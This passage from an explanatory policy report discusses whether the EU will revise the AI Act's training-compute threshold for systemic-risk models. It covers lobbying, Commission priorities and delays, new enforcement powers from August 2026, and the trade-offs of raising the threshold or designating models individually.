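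*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research service, also supported regular updates. It proposed set review periods and continuing assessment by regulators and experts. The study does not necessarily represent the Commission's position.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of changes to EU digital law, known as the omnibus. Euronews (2025) reported that the technology lobby CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the package did not raise an "outdated compute threshold." This may be because the Commission had preferred to keep the threshold separate from the wider reforms. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) summarizes the main changes in the final text, which include later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the EU's AI Office.

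Reviewing the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites a press report on an internal note. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following months. Bertuzzi describes a tension between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable, which may partly explain the delay, since developers plan training runs well in advance. The disagreement over direction probably also makes a decision harder.

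The EU seems not to have amended the figure by early December 2026. The figure matters more now than when France and Germany first objected to it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would spare some smaller developers, as France and Germany want, but it would also remove the automatic presumption for most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. The Commission could still designate these models individually. It says it has a panel of 60 independent experts to advise on classification and alert the AI Office to systemic risks. Individual designation would suit a handful of unusually efficient models. But if many developers learned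 to train leading models with less compute, the Commission would have to decide most cases individually, and developers could no longer use a fixed number to tell in advance whether their models were covered.
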